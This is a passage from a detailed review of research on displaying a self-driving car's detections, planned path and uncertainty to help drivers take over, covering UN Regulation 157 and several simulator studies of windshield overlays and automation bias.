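# Showing drivers what a self-driving system sees and plans, to help them take over

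## How a car asks the driver to take over, and what it could show

A partly automated car steers and controls its own speed for some of a journey and leaves the rest to a human driver. The driver, who may have been writing an email a moment earlier, has to take over when the car reaches a motorway exit, heavy rain cuts the range of the sensors, or the lane markings run out at a construction site. One proposal for making this handover safer is to show the driver some of what the system has computed, such as the vehicles and obstacles it has detected, the path it plans to drive, and its estimate of how reliable its perception is. This could save time because the sensors have been tracking the road while the driver was doing something else. But a driver with only a few seconds to act may spend them looking at a screen.

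### Level 2, Level 3 and the failure without a warning

The usual terms come from standard J3016 of the Society of Automotive Engineers (SAE), which grades driving automation from Level 0 to Level 5. Level 2 automation steers and controls speed, but the driver must supervise at all times. UN Regulation 171 treats the driver-assistance systems it covers as Level 2. Level 3 automation lets drivers do other things but may prompt them to take back control. An early commercial form is the automated lane keeping system, which works on motorway-type roads. *Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS) and Listing of Self-Driving Vehicles*, a guidance page from Britain's Vehicle Certification Agency, describes such a system as performing the driving task instead of the driver.

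Even specialists sometimes confuse the levels of automation. *Post-Takeover Proficiency in Conditionally Automated Driving* (Gruden, Tomažič and Jakus, 2024) first describes Level 3 cars as still needing human supervision, then quotes the SAE standard and concludes that the driver need not monitor the journey. The second description is correct. A Level 2 driver who follows the instructions is already watching the road when something goes wrong, but a Level 3 driver may know nothing about the traffic around the car, so a display that helps one may do little for the other.

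A takeover request signals that the driver must resume control. *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023), which sets the rules for automated lane keeping systems, calls this a transition demand and lists its triggers. Some are known in advance, such as the end of the motorway stretch. Others arise during the drive, including roadworks, bad weather, an approaching emergency vehicle, missing lane markings and a load falling from a truck. Technical failures also trigger a request, as does the driver unbuckling the seat belt.

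For unplanned events and failures, the regulation ties the takeover request to the moment of detection, so a silent failure, which the system does not notice, triggers no request. For example, the software may mistake a stationary truck for part of the background even though every sensor is working. The regulation describes a similar case, which it calls a "perception malfunction without failure", and requires manufacturers to design the car so that a single such malfunction does not lead to a hazardous event.

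After a takeover request, the driver knows there is a problem and needs the display to show what it is and where. In a silent failure, the display may be the only clue that there is a problem, and the clue may be something missing from the screen, such as a truck that the driver can see through the windshield. The driver is responsible for catching such a failure at Level 2, but at Level 3 may be watching a film instead of the road.

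### The stages of a takeover

After a request, the driver has to look up from the phone or film to the road, scan the scene, decide what to do, return hands and feet to the wheel and pedals, and steer or brake. These steps can overlap. Drivers often reach for the wheel while still scanning the road, and Gruden and colleagues note that some researchers therefore separate visual, mental and physical readiness.

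A picture works poorly for the first step, getting the driver to look up. A driver looking at a phone will miss a new symbol on the dashboard but hear a beep. In the research that Gruden and colleagues review, sounds provoke the fastest reactions, vibration patterns and ambient light reduce effort and raise awareness, and most researchers recommend combining channels. A dashboard picture can delay this step if the driver stops to look at it before looking at the road. A picture also does little to help the driver get their hands on the wheel and feet to the pedals, unless they haven't understood what the signal means.

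Any real gain has to come from helping the driver scan the road and decide what to do. A driver who looks up on a busy motorway must find the obstacle, judge how fast the gap is closing, check the mirrors and choose between braking and changing lane. Outlining the obstacle could help the driver find it sooner, and a mark on the free lane could speed up the choice. Researchers often classify such aids using a four-stage model of automation support, which runs from gathering information to carrying out the action. In the last stage of the takeover, a line displayed on the road could help the driver steer steadily, as long as it marks a safe path.

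The value of a display that saves the driver time depends on the time budget, which is the time between the takeover request and the point at which the driver must have acted. Budgets vary widely between experiments. According to Gruden and colleagues, a literature review by Eriksson and Stanton found 3, 4, 5, 6, 7 and 9 seconds to be the most common. Sanghavi and colleagues obtained the quickest reactions with three seconds, but the safest and least demanding ones with seven. Tan and Zhang found that drivers understood the situation best with 16 to 30 seconds. Saving one second matters a great deal when the budget is three seconds but hardly at all when it is thirty, and a display that takes four seconds to read is useless in a three-second budget.

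Drivers need time to settle back into driving after they touch the brake. Gruden and colleagues measured this time by pooling data from two Level 3 simulator studies, in which drivers took over four times per scenario on a city road. Weaving and speed steadied after eight to ten seconds, but heart rate and skin conductance took longer. They also cite studies that found longer settling times. Kim and colleagues had drivers say "stable" once they felt in full command, and the averages in three studies were 11.5, 22.7 and 28.7 seconds. Zhang and colleagues recorded poor lane keeping for more than five minutes in about a quarter of their drivers. Time budgets for takeovers in the reviewed literature average six seconds, so many participants must have met the hazard before they had settled. In an earlier study by Gruden's group, some drivers pressed the brake and then did nothing else to prevent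 the collision.

### What the driving system computes, and what a display could draw

The driving software works in stages. Suppose a truck has just lost part of its load on a motorway. Detection turns the sensor signals into a list of things with positions and speeds: the lane markings, a van on the left, an object on the road 140 metres ahead. Prediction estimates where each will be over the next few seconds. The van will probably pass, and the object will stay where it is. Together, these results form the environment model (also called the world model), the system's internal representation of the road, the objects and their likely motion. Planning then selects the planned path, the trajectory the car is meant to follow over the next few seconds, which here might mean braking in the lane. Self-monitoring runs alongside these stages and checks whether the sensors work, how far they can currently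 reach and how reliable the other results are.

Each link in the chain offers something to draw:

| Stage | What it produces | What a display could show |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Positions and speeds of lanes, vehicles and obstacles | Outlines around real objects, or small vehicle figures on a screen |
| Prediction | Likely motion of each object | Arrows, or a shaded area where the van will be |
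| Planning | The planned path and the next manoeuvre | A ribbon along the lane, or a symbol for braking or a lane change |
| Self-monitoring | Faults, sensor range, confidence | An uncertainty display, such as a bar or a change of colour |

An uncertainty display shows the system's estimate of how reliable its own perception or driving is. Because the system produces this estimate itself, the estimate can be wrong when the driver needs it most.

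Any approved Level 3 car already has the information a display would need. United Nations rules require the system to determine the road geometry and the traffic in its own and neighbouring lanes, anticipate the behaviour of other road users, and check itself continuously for failures. A car that can change lanes may start a lane change only if it predicts that the relevant part of the target lane will stay free. Whether to show this information to the driver, and where, are separate decisions.

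A head-down display is a screen in the dashboard or centre console, so the driver has to look away from the road to see it. A plain head-up display shows symbols on the windshield but does not tie them to objects outside. An augmented-reality display projects or simulates graphics on the windshield so that they line up with real objects. The driver doesn't have to match a small picture to a large scene, but a slightly misaligned graphic can point to the wrong car, and any graphic covers some of the view.

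The display also needs to be faithful. A display is faithful to the degree that it shows the information the driving system acts on. If a carmaker fed the screen from a simpler process than the one that steers, a driver who saw an obstacle on the screen could not conclude that the car would brake for it. Even a perfectly faithful display of detected objects doesn't show what the car plans to do. The system may have detected an object and wrongly decided that it can drive over it.

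A takeover request often means that the system can no longer calculate where the car should go. If lane markings are missing, for example, the system loses the information it used to plan the path. The United Nations' text includes the loss of data needed to calculate the driving path among its examples of a technical failure. In milder cases the system still has a valid plan, but it may be a stopgap, such as slowing down in the lane until the driver reacts, when a competent driver would move to the free lane. The planned path is therefore not the same as advice to the driver. A green ribbon on the road may show where the car is going before the request, but a driver who follows it afterwards could be led straight to an obstacle. A designer who wants to give advice has to compute it for the driver, using whatever parts of the environment model are still reliable.

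### What a display can do to the driver's attention and trust

Psychologists divide situation awareness into three levels, each building on the one before: perceiving what is around, understanding what it means and anticipating what comes next. In the example of the lost load, the driver perceives an object and a van, understands that the object blocks the lane, and anticipates that the van will pass within two seconds and leave a gap. An outline around the object helps the driver only with perception. An arrow towards the free lane may get the driver through the manoeuvre without any situation awareness.

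That second effect is useful when the arrow is right. Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a system's advice, or on the absence of a warning, without checking. A driver with this bias steers where the arrow points without checking the mirror. Relying on the absence of a warning is harder to study and probably more dangerous. If the display marks every vehicle the system detects, an unmarked stretch of road looks empty, but when the system fails without warning, there may be a vehicle there.

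Attentional tunnelling has a different cause, in that the driver concentrates on a display or symbol and misses the rest of the scene. Moving the picture from the dashboard to the windshield does not remove the problem, because a driver can look straight at the road and still attend only to the glowing box on it. A bright outline around the fallen load could make the driver miss the motorcycle beside it.

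Trust calibration is how closely a driver's reliance on the system matches the system's reliability. A driver who grabs the wheel at every bend relies on it too little, and one who keeps reading while the car drifts out of its lane relies on it too much. A display that raises trust improves calibration for the first driver but worsens it for the second. Higher trust scores are therefore not evidence of better takeovers, and they can be a bad sign if the system fails without warning.

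### How researchers measure a takeover

Most studies report reaction time. According to a review by Gruden and colleagues, researchers usually measure it from the takeover request until the driver turns the steering wheel by more than two degrees or presses the brake pedal beyond ten per cent. Reaction time is easy to record but can be misleading, because a display that startled drivers into stamping on the brake would score well. The review cites three groups of researchers who found that reaction time alone is not enough to judge the quality of a takeover. It also cites work by Gold and colleagues in which some interfaces made drivers react sooner but act worse.

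Experimenters can instead count how many drivers chose the correct manoeuvre, such as changing lanes to the left when a car blocked the right. This measure is more closely related to safety, but it depends on the experimenter's view of what was correct and ignores how smoothly the driver performed the manoeuvre. If a display gives advice that is always right, drivers who understood the situation and drivers who merely obeyed get the same score, and only trials with wrong or missing advice can distinguish them.

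Time to collision is the distance to an object divided by the speed at which the gap closes, so a car 30 metres from an obstacle and closing at 10 metres per second has three seconds left. Researchers usually report the lowest value during the manoeuvre, which shows how close the car came to hitting the object. Each value covers only one object. If a driver swerves early around the fallen load and cuts off the van, the value for the load stays high, and the near miss with the van appears only if researchers measured that too. Gruden and colleagues add that neither reaction time nor minimum time to collision measures how the driver copes afterwards.

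Eye trackers record when the driver first looks at the road, how long they look at a display and whether they glance at the mirrors, but not what they take in. A long look at a symbol may be careful reading or attentional tunnelling, and the gaze data are similar in both cases.

Questionnaires record drivers' own impressions of their trust, workload and understanding of the situation. Some experimenters freeze the simulation and ask drivers where the other vehicles were, which tests awareness more directly but interrupts the drive. A convincing study of a display would combine several of these measures and include some trials in which the system was wrong.

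### What the UN rules make a Level 3 car show

Regulation 157 entered into force on 22 January 2021, according to the United Nations treaty record, and at first limited the systems to 60 km/h. Amendments that GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2022) records raised the limit to 130 km/h and added lane changes. They took effect in January 2023, and the United Nations' text in that version sets out the takeover request as a sequence:

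| Moment | What the car must do |
|---|---|
| Request begins | Give a visual signal together with a sound, a vibration or both; show a picture of hands and a steering wheel that instructs the driver to take over; change the look of the status light; stop films and other non-driving activities on the car's own screens |
| After 4 seconds at the latest | Escalate the warning, include a constant or pulsing haptic signal unless the car is standing still, and keep the warning escalated until the request ends |
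| After 10 seconds at the earliest | If the driver has not responded, begin the minimum risk manoeuvre: switch on the hazard lights, make the warning more urgent (for instance with red flashing) and slow down, normally at no more than 4 m/s² |
| Standstill | Switch the system off, leave the hazard lights on and stay put until somebody drives the car manually |

In a severe failure, the car may begin the minimum risk manoeuvre at once. These rules don't cover the driver's own phone, since only the car's built-in screens have to go blank.

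The regulation requires the car to inform the driver of the system's status, failures, takeover requests, minimum risk manoeuvres, emergency manoeuvres and lane changes. It does not require a display of detected objects, predictions, the planned path or uncertainty. The closest required information to a plan is the signal that a lane change is under way. Manufacturers may add explanatory text or warning symbols to the picture of the hands. The car's data recorder must store whether each request came from a planned event, an unplanned event or a fault, but the car has to tell the driver the reason only when it is a fault, which needs its own visual signal.

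The checks on the driver have the same emphasis. If the driver responds to a request by taking the wheel, the system may switch off on that basis only after confirming that the driver is attentive, which the regulation defines by eye direction or head movement. The system therefore monitors the driver's eyes and hands but doesn't check whether the driver has understood the scene, the stage of the takeover in which a picture could help most.

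In those ten seconds, a car at 130 km/h covers about 360 metres, but the regulation requires its sensors to reach only 150 metres ahead, a little over four seconds of travel. If a fallen load comes into range at that distance, there is no time to wait for the driver, so the system itself must be able to stop behind a stationary obstacle and must keep driving throughout the request. For a planned event, the request has to come early enough for the car to stop by itself before the event. At 130 km/h with normal braking, that is more than half a kilometre ahead. Simulator studies that leave the driver six seconds from a collision are harsher than this, and resemble a severe failure, or a car that does not meet the rules, more than an ordinary handover in an approved car.

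Several later changes concern other parts of the regulation. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2026) lists four supplements for 2023 to 2025, which deal with matters such as data records, electromagnetic interference and lane changes. It also lists a proposal on approval across several countries, due for a vote in March 2027. In June 2026 a UN forum adopted the first global rules for fully autonomous driving systems, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). The rules do not cover assisted systems, according to The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*, and officials expect them to enter into force in January 2027.

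Mercedes-Benz obtained German approval under Regulation 157 in 2021 for Drive Pilot, a Level 3 system that at first drove at up to 60 km/h in heavy motorway traffic. Its most prominent signal is a set of small lights in the steering wheel rim, one of the places the regulation suggests. They glow turquoise while the system drives and turn red at a takeover request. A driver can tell from the colour who has control, but not whether a truck has shed its load ahead or which lane is free.

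## Marking the hazard, the free lane or the manoeuvre at the request

The lights on Drive Pilot's steering wheel don't help the driver find the hazard or choose a manoeuvre. A windshield graphic shown with the takeover request could help with both. *Rolling out the red (and green) carpet* (Eriksson, Petermeijer and colleagues, 2019) compared three such graphics with a plain seat vibration in a simulated Level 3 car. One marked the hazard, one showed whether the next lane was free, and one showed the driver what to do.

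### Four stages of support and four displays

The graphics follow the four-stage model of automation support, which Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens published in 2000. Suppose a car comes up behind a tractor. Picking out the tractor is information acquisition. Working out that the tractor is much slower and that the left lane is free is information analysis. Choosing to overtake is decision selection, and turning the wheel is action implementation. A machine may do much or little of the work at each stage, so two first-stage warning systems can still differ a good deal.

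A Level 3 car that issues a takeover request can no longer carry out the last stage safely. Eriksson and colleagues reasoned that it might still carry out the other three and show the driver the results. They expected help from later stages to let drivers decide faster and more correctly. They did not expect quicker first reactions, because grabbing the wheel takes little thought.

Every takeover request came as a vibration from 48 small motors in the seat. In one drive the vibration was the only signal, and in the other three a simulated augmented-reality display added a graphic:

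| Display | Stage of support | If the driver should change lane | If the driver should brake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vibration only | Acquiring information (low) | No graphic | No graphic |
| Sphere | Acquiring information (high) | Blue sphere over the slow vehicle ahead | The same blue sphere |
| Carpet | Analysing information | Wide green carpet in the left lane | Narrow red barrier along the lane markings |
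| Arrow | Selecting a decision | Green arrow pointing left | Red arrow pointing backwards |

The carpet shows whether the left lane is free and lets the driver decide what to do, while the arrow shows which manoeuvre to make. The two differ less in practice than in the model, because a red barrier along the lane markings is nearly an instruction to stay in the lane, and both graphics use green for go and red for stop.

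The graphics also changed with the traffic. The green carpet and green arrow disappeared once the cars approaching in the left lane were within two seconds of the driver's car, and the red barrier stayed until all those cars had passed.

### Twelve seconds to the slow vehicle

The simulated car drives at 110 km/h in the right lane of a two-lane highway, behind a truck, tractor or moped doing 58 km/h. The takeover request comes 12 seconds before the car would hit the slower vehicle, which is roughly twice the average time budget in the literature that Gruden and colleagues reviewed. The car is closing at 52 km/h, or 14.4 metres per second, so the slower vehicle is about 173 metres ahead when the request comes.

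Meanwhile, a group of faster cars approaches in the left lane at 150 km/h, closing on the driver's car at 40 km/h, or 11.1 metres per second. In the braking scenario, the group is 50 metres behind at the moment of the request, and its first car draws level after about 4.5 seconds. In the lane-change scenario, the group is 165 metres behind and needs about 15 seconds. Eriksson and colleagues' manuscript and the published article both give 1 second for the longer distance, which is probably a slip for 15, because a car would have to close at almost 600 km/h to cover 165 metres in 1 second.

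The two scenarios look the same through the windshield, with the slow vehicle in the same place. The right manoeuvre depends entirely on how far back the fast cars are, which a driver can learn only from the mirrors, a look over the shoulder, or the display.

In the lane-change scenario, the left lane stays open longer than the driver takes to reach the slow vehicle. Braking shortens that opening. If the driver's car had already slowed to 58 km/h, the group would be closing at 92 km/h and cover the 165 metres in six and a half seconds. In the braking scenario, the only good option is to slow down and wait, because a driver who pulls out after five or six seconds steers into the path of the passing group, and one who keeps going at 110 km/h hits the slow vehicle.

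Eriksson and colleagues counted a takeover in the lane-change scenario as successful if the driver changed lanes before the fast cars passed. In the braking scenario, the driver had to wait until all of them had passed. A cautious driver who stayed behind the slow vehicle while the left lane was free therefore counted as a failure. In the published version, they argue that braking so heavily on a highway is hardly a success and may cause a third vehicle to hit the car from behind.

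The 25 drivers were 19 to 36 years old and sat in a fixed BMW mock-up, playing Angry Birds on a tablet in the centre console while the car drove itself. Only two drove daily, and five had driven less than once a month or not at all in the past year. Each of the four drives lasted about 12 minutes and contained six takeovers, three of each scenario, about 110 seconds apart. The instruction form explained every graphic and stated that a slow vehicle would be the reason for the requests and that the automation would work perfectly, but it did not mention the cars coming from behind.

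### What the drivers did

The graphics made no clear difference to first reactions. With every display, the median driver looked at the windshield about one and a half seconds after the request and had a hand on the wheel after about two. The first steering movement followed at 2.0 to 2.3 seconds, with no statistically significant difference between the displays in either scenario. Damböck found something similar in his dissertation *Automationseffekte im Fahrzeug* (2013). His drivers needed about two and a half seconds to look up and put their hands on the wheel, whatever the situation. They took over the driving itself after three to six seconds.

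The differences appeared in what drivers did next. Eriksson and colleagues give these figures in their manuscript:

| Measure | Vibration only | Sphere | Carpet | Arrow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Braking scenario: success | 77.3% | 78.7% | 85.3% | 84.0% |
| Braking scenario: driver braked | 88.0% | 86.7% | 96.0% | 96.0% |
| Braking scenario: median time to first braking | 3.56 s | 3.14 s | 3.33 s | 3.04 s |
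| Braking scenario: median time to lane change | 20.46 s | 20.94 s | 21.36 s | 20.76 s |
| Lane-change scenario: success | 96.0% | 86.7% | 100% | 100% |
| Lane-change scenario: driver braked needlessly | 12.0% | 33.3% | 2.7% | 6.7% |
| Lane-change scenario: median time to lane change | 6.97 s | 6.65 s | 5.54 s | 5.54 s |

With 25 drivers and three takeovers per scenario, each percentage is out of 75 takeovers. (The researchers excluded 13 of the experiment's 600 takeovers, but the percentages match whole numbers out of 75, so the exclusions don't seem to have affected them.) In the braking scenario, drivers made the right choice 58 times with the vibration alone and 64 times with the carpet. Those six extra successes could come from just two drivers who chose wrong every time without the carpet and right every time with it.

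Eriksson and colleagues conclude that the carpet and arrow improved decisions, but they report no significance test for the success or braking rates. A rough comparison of 58 and 64 successes out of 75, treating every takeover as independent, gives a p-value of about 0.2, so a difference at least that large would occur by chance in about one experiment in five if the carpet had no effect. Each driver contributed several takeovers, so they were not independent, and a proper test would give a somewhat different figure. The gain may be real, but this experiment is too small to establish it.

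The evidence on timing is firmer, because the researchers tested it. In the lane-change scenario, drivers moved over significantly sooner with the arrow than with the vibration alone or the sphere, and sooner with the carpet than with the vibration alone. The arrow and the carpet, the two more informative graphics, each shortened the median time by 1.4 seconds compared with the vibration alone. At a steady speed, a driver would start overtaking about 93 metres from the slow vehicle instead of 73.

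Lane-change times also varied less between drivers with the arrow. The middle half spanned 1.2 seconds, against 1.9 with the vibration alone and 2.8 with the sphere. This spread may matter more for safety than the median. In an earlier review of takeover times, Eriksson and Stanton found a median of about 2.5 seconds, but some drivers needed up to 15. They argued that designers who plan for the average driver leave out a large part of the population.

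In the braking scenario, the arrow made drivers brake quickly and hard. Drivers changed lanes slightly later with the carpet than with the arrow, possibly because they waited for the red barrier to disappear. Neither effect is clearly good or bad. Hard braking, for example, helps if the slow vehicle is close, but otherwise it may surprise the driver behind.

Some drivers pulled out when they should have waited, even though the information they were shown was correct. This happened in 11 of the 75 takeovers with the red barrier and 12 of the 75 with the red arrow, and each time the fast cars had to brake. The researchers suggest a more forceful interface, for example one with speech. Some of these drivers may have decided to overtake before they took in the graphic. The experiment can't show whether a driver missed the graphic or ignored it.

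Drivers rated the arrow and the carpet as more useful than the sphere. The article reports that both were also rated more useful than vibration alone, but its table shows a significant difference only for the arrow. Average workload ratings fell from about 32 to 27 on a 100-point scale with the carpet and arrow, though no pair of displays differed significantly after correction for multiple tests.

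### Why marking the hazard alone may have hurt

Eriksson and colleagues expected the sphere to help a little, but drivers who saw it braked needlessly in 25 of 75 takeovers, compared with 9 with the vibration alone. In ten of the 75, they stayed behind the slow vehicle until the fast cars had passed, compared with three without any graphic. The increase in needless braking is hard to attribute to chance, although as few as nine drivers could account for all 25 cases.

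Drivers may have read the sphere as a sign of danger and braked as a precaution, or they may not have known what it meant and slowed down to gain time. The sphere may also have hidden a cue that people normally use when braking, how fast the image of the vehicle ahead grows as they approach it. The researchers mention this possibility but point out that the sphere also grew as the gap closed, so some of the cue was still there.

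Drivers were worse at telling the two scenarios apart with the sphere than with the vibration alone. A simple measure of this is the braking rate in the braking scenario minus the rate in the lane-change scenario, which would be 100 points for a driver who always brakes when needed and never otherwise. The difference was 76 points with the vibration alone, 53 with the sphere, 89 with the arrow and 93 with the carpet. Drivers do not seem to have simply taken the sphere as an order to brake, which should have made them brake more in both scenarios. In the braking scenario they braked in 86.7% of takeovers with the sphere, slightly less than the 88.0% with the vibration alone.

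That is less strange given how little the sphere added. The drivers already knew from the instructions that a slow vehicle would be ahead, and it was always in their own lane. The sphere marked something they would have found at once on an otherwise simple road, and it gave no hint about the cars behind. The carpet and the arrow both supplied the one fact the choice depended on. The results fit the idea that later stages of support work better, but they fit equally well the simpler idea that a graphic helps if it contains the missing fact. The carpet result favours the simpler idea, because the carpet helped drivers choose the manoeuvre as well as the arrow did, although it belongs to an earlier stage.

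On a busier road, drivers may well not know where the hazard is, and marking it could then help, but the experiment does not test that case.

The order of the scenarios may also explain part of the sphere's poor results. Braking and lane-change scenarios strictly alternated in the drives with the vibration alone, the carpet and the arrow, so a driver who noticed the pattern could guess the right manoeuvre before checking a mirror. In the sphere drive the order was lane change, brake, brake, lane change, lane change, brake. A driver expecting alternation would have prepared to brake at the fifth takeover, when the left lane was free. The researchers varied the order in which people used the four displays but kept the sequence within each drive fixed, and they recommend randomised situations for future work.

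### Looking at the graphic instead of the mirror

Drivers changed lanes faster with the arrow, but that is an improvement only if they still checked that the lane was free. Eriksson and colleagues tried to find out by measuring which way drivers' heads pointed. They also had eye-tracking data but judged it less reliable.

In the braking scenario, about 70 metres after the request, drivers who had only the vibration had their heads turned further from the road ahead than drivers who saw the arrow. At 110 km/h, that is about 2.3 seconds after the request, just after the hands reach the wheel, when a driver would be checking the left lane. The researchers suggest that the arrow may have made this check less necessary, or that it may have held the drivers' gaze, which would be attentional tunnelling.

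Either reading is worrying if the arrow could be wrong, since in both cases fewer drivers were themselves looking for the fast cars. But the evidence is weak. Drivers can look at a mirror by moving only their eyes, which the measurement could miss, and the researchers ran a separate test at every point along the road, so they describe the results as only indicative.

An earlier experiment in *Designing take over scenarios for automated driving* (Lorenz, Kerschbaum and Schumann, 2014) gives more direct evidence. In it, 46 people rode in a simulated Level 3 car at up to 120 km/h on a three-lane motorway. After about eight minutes, a crashed car blocked their lane and a takeover request gave them seven seconds. One group saw a green corridor on the road marking a safe way past, another saw a red area to keep out of, and a third saw no overlay. *Take-Over Concepts for Highly Automated Driving*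 (Wisselmann, 2014), a set of slides from a BMW project leader, lists the study in an overview of simulator work with about 400 BMW employees. These employees may not react like ordinary customers.

Again, the overlays did not change how quickly drivers first responded. Drivers began to steer or brake after an average of 2.86 seconds with the red area, 2.91 with the green corridor and 3.03 with neither, and the differences were not statistically significant. But about four in five drivers without an overlay steered round the crash without braking, whereas more than half of the drivers in each overlay group both steered and braked. The green corridor led to safer paths with gentler accelerations, but drivers who saw it were also less likely to indicate or to look in the side mirror.

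One would expect this pattern from automation bias, with the manoeuvre getting smoother while drivers check less for themselves. The corridor in the simulator was safe, so skipping the mirror had no consequences. The researchers could identify the missed glances as a fault only because they recorded them separately from the driving.

The researchers also interpreted braking differently in the two experiments. Lorenz and colleagues treated more frequent braking as a sign of a better takeover, since it made the swerve less violent, whereas Eriksson and colleagues treated braking in the lane-change scenario as a sign of confusion. Both interpretations make sense, because a crashed car in the lane with seven seconds left calls for more caution than a tractor twelve seconds away. But because of this difference, braking figures from such studies can't be combined to decide whether overlays help.

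### Two further overlay studies

*Augmented reality versus classical HUD to take over from automated driving* (Langlois and Soualmi, 2016) compared an overlay with an ordinary head-up display. The 26 drivers, tested in a simulator, had been out of the driving loop, as in a Level 3 car, and had ten seconds to take over. They had to change lane to follow the navigation system while traffic in the destination lane was slowing down. They also drove the whole way by hand for comparison.

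For up to 30 seconds after the handover, drivers pressed the brake pedal more abruptly than in manual driving, and the car slowed more sharply. Both effects were smaller with the overlay, and drivers also changed lane further ahead of the last possible point. Eriksson and colleagues found no difference in the time to the first reaction here either.

Both groups saw a picture on the windshield, so merely having one can't explain the gain over an ordinary head-up display. However, the results concern smoothness and anticipation, and the task was a planned lane change rather than a response to a sudden obstacle. Langlois and Soualmi wrote that situation awareness seemed to be better with the overlay, but that they still needed to analyse the eye-tracking data and the drivers' comments to confirm it.

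In *Acting together by mutual control*, Zimmermann, Bauer and colleagues (2014) studied 25 people in a lane-change scenario where vehicles cooperate. Their abstract describes control as mutual between driver and car and gives no SAE level, so the study is only loosely comparable with a Level 3 takeover. The interface relied mainly on augmented reality, and Eriksson and colleagues report that combining a carpet and an arrow raised the success rate. Because drivers saw both graphics together, we can't tell which one helped.

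Zimmermann and colleagues also found a U-shaped relation between workload and performance. If that holds more generally, an overlay that makes driving feel easier may not improve how people drive, and the lower workload ratings for the carpet and arrow in the later experiment are weak evidence about safety.

Across these studies, overlays changed what drivers did after the first two or three seconds, but their first reaction stayed about the same. This fits the order of a takeover, in which drivers must look up before an overlay can help them.

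### When the graphic is wrong

In Eriksson and colleagues' simulator, the green carpet appeared only when the left lane was free, and the arrow always indicated the correct manoeuvre. This is a generous assumption for a car that requests a takeover, because whatever prompted the request, such as heavy rain or a faulty sensor, may also make the graphic unreliable. A car that could always identify the correct manoeuvre would need the driver only when it could not, or was not allowed to, perform it. Such cars are possible, for instance if the manufacturer has approval for lane keeping but not for lane changes.

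Automation bias could then cause what Eriksson and colleagues call an error of commission, such as following a green arrow into an occupied lane, or an error of omission, such as failing to brake because no red arrow appeared. Their experiment did not put drivers in either situation, and they suggest both for further research.

Even when a display's advice is correct by its own rule, its safety depends on the cutoff the designer chooses. The green graphics in the experiment stayed on until the first fast car was two seconds away, which is 22 metres at a closing speed of 40 km/h. If the driver moved over at that moment without accelerating, the car behind would have to brake immediately at nearly 3 m/s² to avoid a collision, leaving its driver no time to react. The median driver moved over much earlier, when the first car was about 100 metres back, but a slower driver could have followed a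 green sign into a tight gap.

Wrong cues have been tested more directly outside driving. In *Fast, Accurate, but Sometimes Too-Compelling Support* (2023), people searched for a target while wearing an augmented-reality headset. An arrow or a small map showed where the target was, while an icon showed only what it looked like. People searched faster with the arrow or the map than with the icon, and the arrow also made them more accurate. When the cues were wrong, the types that had helped most led to the worst results, because people followed them without sufficiently checking that the object was the right one.

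The headset experiment closely parallels windshield graphics in one respect. Drivers acted fastest on the green arrow and the carpet, so these graphics are the most likely to mislead them if they fail. The experiment otherwise differs greatly from a takeover. Its search task carried no risk of a crash, whereas a driver has strong reasons to check the mirrors for other cars but only a few seconds to do so. The researchers also scripted the errors. They recommend testing other levels of reliability and real computer vision, since people may rely less on a cue that fails more often.

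The success rates in the braking scenario, taken at face value, allow a rough estimate of how reliable a carpet would have to be. They were 77.3% with the vibration alone and 85.3% with a correct carpet as well. Suppose that in a share *e* of these takeovers the car overlooks the fast cars and shows a green carpet instead of the red barrier, and that *w* per cent of drivers then notice the cars and wait. The overall success rate, in per cent, is 85.3 × (1 − *e*) + *w* × *e*. It falls below 77.3%, making the vibration alone the better option, once *e* exceeds 8 ÷ (85.3 − *w*). This limit is about 9% if every driver follows the wrong carpet and about 18% if 40% of drivers catch the mistake.

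These limits look easy to meet partly because they treat every failure as equally bad. A driver who pulls out wrongly with the vibration alone may still have glanced at the mirror and forced their way into a gap that was barely large enough, whereas a driver who trusts a green carpet may not have looked at all. If mistakes made by trusting the carpet caused crashes ten times as often, a much smaller error rate would cancel its benefit. Nobody can estimate *w* from an experiment in which the carpet was always right.

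To measure *w*, a study would have to let drivers get used to a reliable graphic and then show green when a car is coming, rarely enough that drivers don't expect errors and check every time. Drivers spent twelve minutes with each display, with a request about every two minutes, which is too short for habits to form. Eriksson and colleagues propose a long-term study on real roads to see whether drivers gradually stop checking the blind spot, or get annoyed with the display and switch it off.

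## How much to explain in the request, and on which display

A carmaker could show the free lane on the dashboard screen instead of the windshield, add a line of text giving the reason for the request, or have the car speak the reason aloud. These options take time because the driver has to look away from the road or listen to a sentence. Researchers have varied how much the request explains and which display it uses, but they have often changed both at once.

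### An overlay and a dashboard screen in city traffic

Lindemann, Muller and Rigoll (2019), in *Exploring the Use of Augmented Reality Interfaces for Driver Assistance*, compared an augmented-reality display with a conventional head-down display in a simulated Level 3 car. They built three urban scenarios in which the takeover request was unplanned and came at short notice. Their mixed-reality simulator, which combined physical equipment with computer graphics, showed the overlay on a simulated windshield and kept its graphics attached to places in the street. The overlay supported drivers in the last moments before the takeover and through the first seconds of manual driving.

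The results depended on what the driver had to do first. When drivers had to steer immediately after taking over, they guided the car better and had a lower workload with the overlay than with the dashboard screen. When they only had to change speed quickly, they reacted more slowly with the overlay. The overlay still scored better on most of the user-centred measures, including comfort and helpfulness.

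When a driver has to steer around something, a graphic on the road can show where the car can go, right where the driver is already looking. A driver who only has to brake doesn't need a path, so any time spent on the graphic is wasted, and at 50 km/h the car covers 14 metres every second. Another explanation, more favourable to the overlay, is that drivers with the dashboard screen may have braked as a precaution before they knew why.

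The comparison also changed both whether the graphic was in the driver's line of sight and whether it lined up with the road, since a dashboard screen can't attach a graphic to the road. Either difference could explain the better steering. Separating them would require a third display that shows ordinary symbols on the windshield, not aligned with the road.

### From a bare request to advice

How much a request should explain is a separate choice from where it appears, and designers have not agreed on it. Colley, Gruler and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating the Design of Information Presentation in Take-Over Requests in Automated Vehicles*, reviewed 32 papers on such interfaces from 2010 to 2020 and found no common approach. Most of the interfaces showed the bare request or added a reason, and only eight gave more detail. Twenty-two used head-down displays. The researchers sorted the information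 into four levels:

| Level | What the request contains |
|---|---|
| Abstract | A takeover is necessary, and how soon |
| Less abstract | The reason as well |
| Less specific | Data such as the distance to the takeover point, other vehicles nearby and the speed limit |
| Specific | Raw data, for example graphics on objects in the scene or the distance to the vehicle ahead |

They then ran an online study in which 225 people experienced, on their own monitors, a simulated takeover at a construction site. The car let its user do other things until the takeover request, as at Level 3. Each person saw one of nine versions, so each version had about 25 people. Eight versions paired each of the four levels with either a visual display alone or a visual display plus sound, and the ninth showed no information.

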